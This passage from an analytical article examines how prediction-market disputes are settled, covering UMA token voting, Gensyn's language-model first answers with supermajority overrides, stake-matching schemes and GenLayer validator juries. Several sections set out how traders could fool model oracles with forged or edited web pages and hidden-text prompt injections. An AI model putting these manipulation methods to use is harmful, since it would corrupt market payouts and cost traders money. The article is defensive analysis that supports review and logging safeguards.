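One voter, known as Scout, admitted to betting on disputed markets while voting on them, and defended the practice. Scout lost a place on the committee of UMA.rocks, a service that votes on behalf of many token holders, over allegations of earlier market manipulation, which Scout denies. Scout argues that people without a bet spend at most five minutes on a dispute, while people with one do proper research. The claim about people without a bet is plausible, since the penalty for a careless vote is small. However, a bet gives a voter a reason to look for evidence on one side, and to vote for that side even after finding that it is wrong.

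A large majority doesn't remove these doubts. Garrick Wilhelm, a trader in Canada, bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah would not agree to a ceasefire. Israel then reached a truce with the Lebanese government, and 87% of the votes were cast for the reading that this covered Hezbollah, which may well be the better one. But a few large holders can cast most of the votes in such a majority, and the penalty encourages others to join them. Wilhelm would also have had to risk more than his $567 to challenge an answer, because the usual bond is $750.

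Most of Polymarket's competitors decide disputes themselves. Polymarket's staff did so until early 2022, when the company settled with the CFTC over alleged violations of US rules. According to the Journal, handing disputes to token holders also supported Polymarket's argument that it was an offshore platform beyond US regulation. An operator's staff would have their own interests, but traders would at least know who made the decision.

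### How many votes should overturn a model

Based on a short calculation, Gensyn suggests having a language model propose the first answer instead of a person. Voters could still overturn the answer, but they would need a much larger majority.

Let e be the probability that the first answer is wrong, and a the share of votes needed to overturn it. Suppose an attacker who wants a wrong payout controls some of the votes, and everyone else votes for the correct answer.

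If the first answer is right, which has probability 1 − e, the attacker needs a share a of the votes to overturn it. If it is wrong, which has probability e, the attacker needs just over 1 − a, which leaves the other voters with less than the share a they need to correct it.

Gensyn measures how easy each attack is by subtracting the required share from 1, which gives 1 − a for overturning a right answer and a for protecting a wrong one. It then multiplies each by the probability that the situation arises. The vulnerability V is the larger of the two results:

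V = max((1 − e)(1 − a), e·a)

Raising a makes the first term smaller and the second larger, so V is lowest where they are equal:

(1 − e)(1 − a) = e·a

1 − e − a + e·a = e·a

a = 1 − e

At that threshold, the vulnerability is V = e(1 − e), where e is the model's error rate. A model that is wrong 5% of the time should have a threshold of 95%, which gives a vulnerability of 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75%.

The result is much worse if traders can shape the first answer, because they can then set e anywhere between 0 and 1 to suit their attack. The worst case is 1 − a when e is 0 and a when e is 1. The larger of these two values is 50% when a is 50%, and higher otherwise. Gensyn therefore concludes that an oracle has a vulnerability of at least 50% if its first answer comes from people with a stake in the outcome.

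Gensyn presents UMA as an example of this with a threshold of 50%. The comparison is loose, because UMA requires 65% of the vote for any answer and repeats the vote if no answer reaches that level. The first proposal has no special protection once the question reaches the voters.

#### When someone plants evidence

In Gensyn's analysis, e stays fixed once the model and the prompt are fixed. Planted evidence can change it. Suppose that traders edit enough web pages to make the model wrong half the time, while the threshold stays at the 95% that suited a good model. The formula then gives

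V = max(0.5 × 0.05, 0.5 × 0.95) = 47.5%

This is a calculation from the formula, not a measurement, and Gensyn leaves manipulation of data sources to later work. By this calculation, the oracle would be almost as vulnerable as if traders wrote the first answer themselves. Anyone with just over 5% of the votes could block the correction of a wrong answer. If the designers had known that e would be 50%, they would have set the threshold at 50%, and the vulnerability would have been 25%.

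V is a score and not the probability of a wrong payout. The same assumptions do give that probability for an attacker who tries for the wrong answer in every market:

| Attacker's share of the votes | 50% threshold | 95% threshold, e = 5% | 95% threshold, e = 50% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 0% | 5% | 50% |
| 60% | 100% | 5% | 50% |
| 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 95% threshold works much better than a 50% threshold against an attacker with 60% of the votes, but worse against one with 20%. At 50%, the honest voters would have outvoted the smaller attacker every time and corrected all the model's mistakes. Because a few wallets dominate UMA's votes, an operator has to plan for both attackers.

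Honest voters will also often disagree too much to reach a 95% threshold. The 87% majority in the ceasefire dispute would have been too small to overturn a model's answer.

Gensyn proposes two refinements, and planted evidence weakens both. One applies when a model's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong outcomes. In a market with five possible outcomes, someone who has bet on one wrong outcome would then benefit from only a quarter of the mistakes, and the best achievable vulnerability would fall from 4.75% to about 1.2%. But a forger plants evidence for the outcome they have bet on, so the mistakes it causes favor that outcome.

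The other refinement sets the threshold for each answer based on the model's stated confidence. Overturning an answer with a stated 30% chance of error would take only 70% of the votes. This works if the stated confidence is accurate and nobody can influence it. A convincing forgery would make the model wrong and confident, so the threshold would be highest on the answers that most need correcting.

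### Matching the stake to the possible gain

Liu and colleagues leave the first answer to people and focus on making a corrupt vote unprofitable. An answer still becomes final if nobody challenges it. After a challenge, their system estimates how much an attacker could gain from a wrong result, based on the value of the bets still open. It settles the market by vote only if voters put enough of their own money at risk.

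If π is the possible gain and α the share of the vote that decides the result, the required stake is

r = π / α

An attacker has to control at least a share α of the stake, worth at least α × r = π, so an attacker who loses all of it loses at least as much as the attack would gain. With $650,000 to win and a threshold of 65%, voters would have to commit $1 million, and the attacker would need to control at least $650,000 of it. Under UMA's 0.1% penalty, an attacker with $650,000 staked would lose $650, and only after voting on the losing side.

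Voters can commit the same stake to several markets, so the system also has to prevent double counting. It divides each market's requirement among its voters in proportion to their commitments and checks that no voter's total share exceeds their stake. For example, a voter with a stake of 1 could secure either of two markets that each require 0.6, but not both, because the total would be 1.2.

The contract pays out as soon as the vote decides the result, but the stake of the voters on the winning side stays locked for a further period. During that time, anyone can post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer. If the reviewer finds that the vote was plainly wrong, those voters lose their stake, which goes towards compensating the traders who lost out. The payout itself is not reversed, so winning traders can use their money immediately, but compensation for the others depends on the quality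 of the review.

Voters also need a reason to check the facts. Liu and colleagues estimated how large a reward would be enough, using UMA's past voters and 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets. For 24 of these markets, the total available stake was too small to meet the requirement. They ran 1,000 simulations for each remaining market under three assumptions about the cost of checking the evidence.

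| Average cost per voter | What it represents | Reward that is enough for 99% of the markets |
|---:|---|---:|
| $0.20 | A check with help from AI | about $20 |
| $1 | About 5 minutes of a person's time | about $120 |
| $4 | About 20 minutes of a person's time | about $480 |

Even the highest figure is below the $750 bond that the loser of a dispute typically forfeits. The rewards are low partly because one or a few large holders can often supply the whole stake, so the system only has to pay for a few people's time. The system makes cheating expensive for the holders who dominate UMA today, but it doesn't attract more of them.

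The estimate of the possible gain may be too low in some cases because the simulation uses only the bets open at the moment of the challenge. In the market on the missile near Beit Shemesh, traders bet another $7 million while the voters were still arguing. A system that fixed the required stake when the challenge began would have sized it for a much smaller market than the one it eventually settled, so it would need to recalculate the stake or stop the trading.

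The security proof also assumes that every voter who checks the evidence learns the truth, that someone appeals every corrupt result and that the reviewer rules correctly. A convincing forgery violates the first assumption and may violate the last. Honest voters who believed the forged page could lose their stake if the reviewer discovered the forgery, and that risk might make careful people unwilling to vote on difficult markets.

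Liu and colleagues exclude ambiguous markets, such as the suit and Strategy markets, which have no single correct answer to enforce. This excludes some of the most expensive disputes, but not most disputes. In 3,323 past UMA votes, 54% ended in "too early", 25% in Yes, 19% in No and 2% in "unknown". Most challenges that reached a vote therefore corrected answers proposed too early and did not require voters to interpret an ambiguous term.

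### Appeals to a larger jury

GenLayer, a blockchain network whose validators run language models, handles appeals by asking more models. The first jury has 5 validators, and each appeal raises the number to one more than twice the previous total, first to 11 and then to 23.

Suppose that an injection fools a certain share of all the models in the network, that each jury is a fresh random selection, and that a simple majority decides. The probability that it fools a majority is then:

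| Models that the injection fools | 5 validators | 11 validators | 23 validators |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 16% | 8% | 2% |
| 60% | 68% | 75% | 84% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the injection works on 30% of the models, two appeals almost eliminate the risk. If it works on 60%, each appeal makes the wrong answer more likely and makes it look better supported. The last row describes a forged page that every model reads and believes. Adding validators doesn't help in that case unless some of them find other evidence.

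An appeal in UMA moves the decision from one proposer to a different group of people, who can discuss the case for a day or more. GenLayer instead adds more judges of the same kind, which is quicker and removes large token holders from the decision but keeps any weaknesses the models share. Gensyn mentions a possible combination in which a cheap model answers first, anyone can pay for a better one, and a token vote remains as the last resort, so each stage would differ from the one before. It would still be wise to let the later stages search for new evidence, because a better model may draw the same conclusion from the same forged page.

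### When people should take over

An operator can't send every market to a person, but review is cheap compared with the money at stake. Kota's rule settles a market automatically only if three models are unanimous and confident, and it was wrong on 2.13% of the markets it settled. Liu and colleagues assume that 20 minutes of a person's time costs $4. At that price, having one person check a market would pay for itself if a mistake cost more than $4 / 0.0213 = $188 and the reviewer caught every error. If the reviewer caught only half the errors, a mistake would have to cost more than $376. Real disputes can take much longer than 20 minutes, but even a $400 review that caught only half the errors would be worthwhile on a market with $40,000 at stake.

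A good forgery can make the models agree, so disagreement between them can't be the only reason for human review. A large market that depends on a single editable page should get human review even if every model gives the same answer, and so should one whose decisive source changed shortly before the deadline. The reviewer also needs an option for questions with no good answer. UMA's voters can split the payout evenly in such cases, though they rarely do.

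It is unclear whether people resist bad evidence better than models do. The closest comparison, the test by Wen and colleagues, can't settle this because it treated the decisions of UMA's voters as correct and included no planted evidence. A direct test would give people and models the same packets of evidence, with and without a forged page, and compare how often each changed a correct verdict.

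Whether human reviewers are harder to fool than models probably depends on the attack. A person who reads a web page in a browser doesn't see white text on a white background, and would find a visible order to answer Yes suspicious. But a false date in an encyclopedia article looks the same to a person as to a model. People are also open to pressure that doesn't work on a model, such as the bribes and death threats in the Beit Shemesh case.

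As part of the normal procedure, UMA's voters read a lot of text from people who want to influence them. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* directs voters to the general rules for the type of question, to the text of the question, which usually links to a source, and to the Discord channels, where traders with money on the market can post whatever supports their side. Some of this text is adversarial context by the definitions used for language models.

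The main advantage a human reviewer has over a model is that they can get evidence that isn't in the packet. A reviewer of the trade agreement market could phone both ministries and ask when the ministers signed. In the Paris temperature case, Météo-France sent people to look at the instrument. A voter who just spends five minutes on the links in a Discord channel gives up this advantage and is not obviously better placed than a model.

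The reviewer also needs a record containing the full prompt, the exact version of the model, its written reasons, and a dated copy of every source as the model read it. Links are not enough, because a forger can restore a page after the verdict. In the trade agreement market, the reviewer could detect the edit by comparing a saved copy that gives 29 June as the date of signature with a live article that now gives 1 July. The record should also list every run, so that nobody can repeat the question until the model gives the answer they want.

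Ideally, the reviewer would read the sources and reach a provisional answer before seeing the model's reasons. In Kota's experiment, models that read each other's arguments often ended up agreeing on a wrong answer, and a fluent argument based on a forged page could persuade a person in the same way.

The written reasons may not show which text changed the verdict, but the operator can check more directly by using the record to rerun the model five times, leaving out a different one of the five pages each time. If the verdict changes from Yes to No only when the encyclopedia article is missing, the reviewer should start with that article's editing history. The operator also needs a few runs with all five pages as a baseline.
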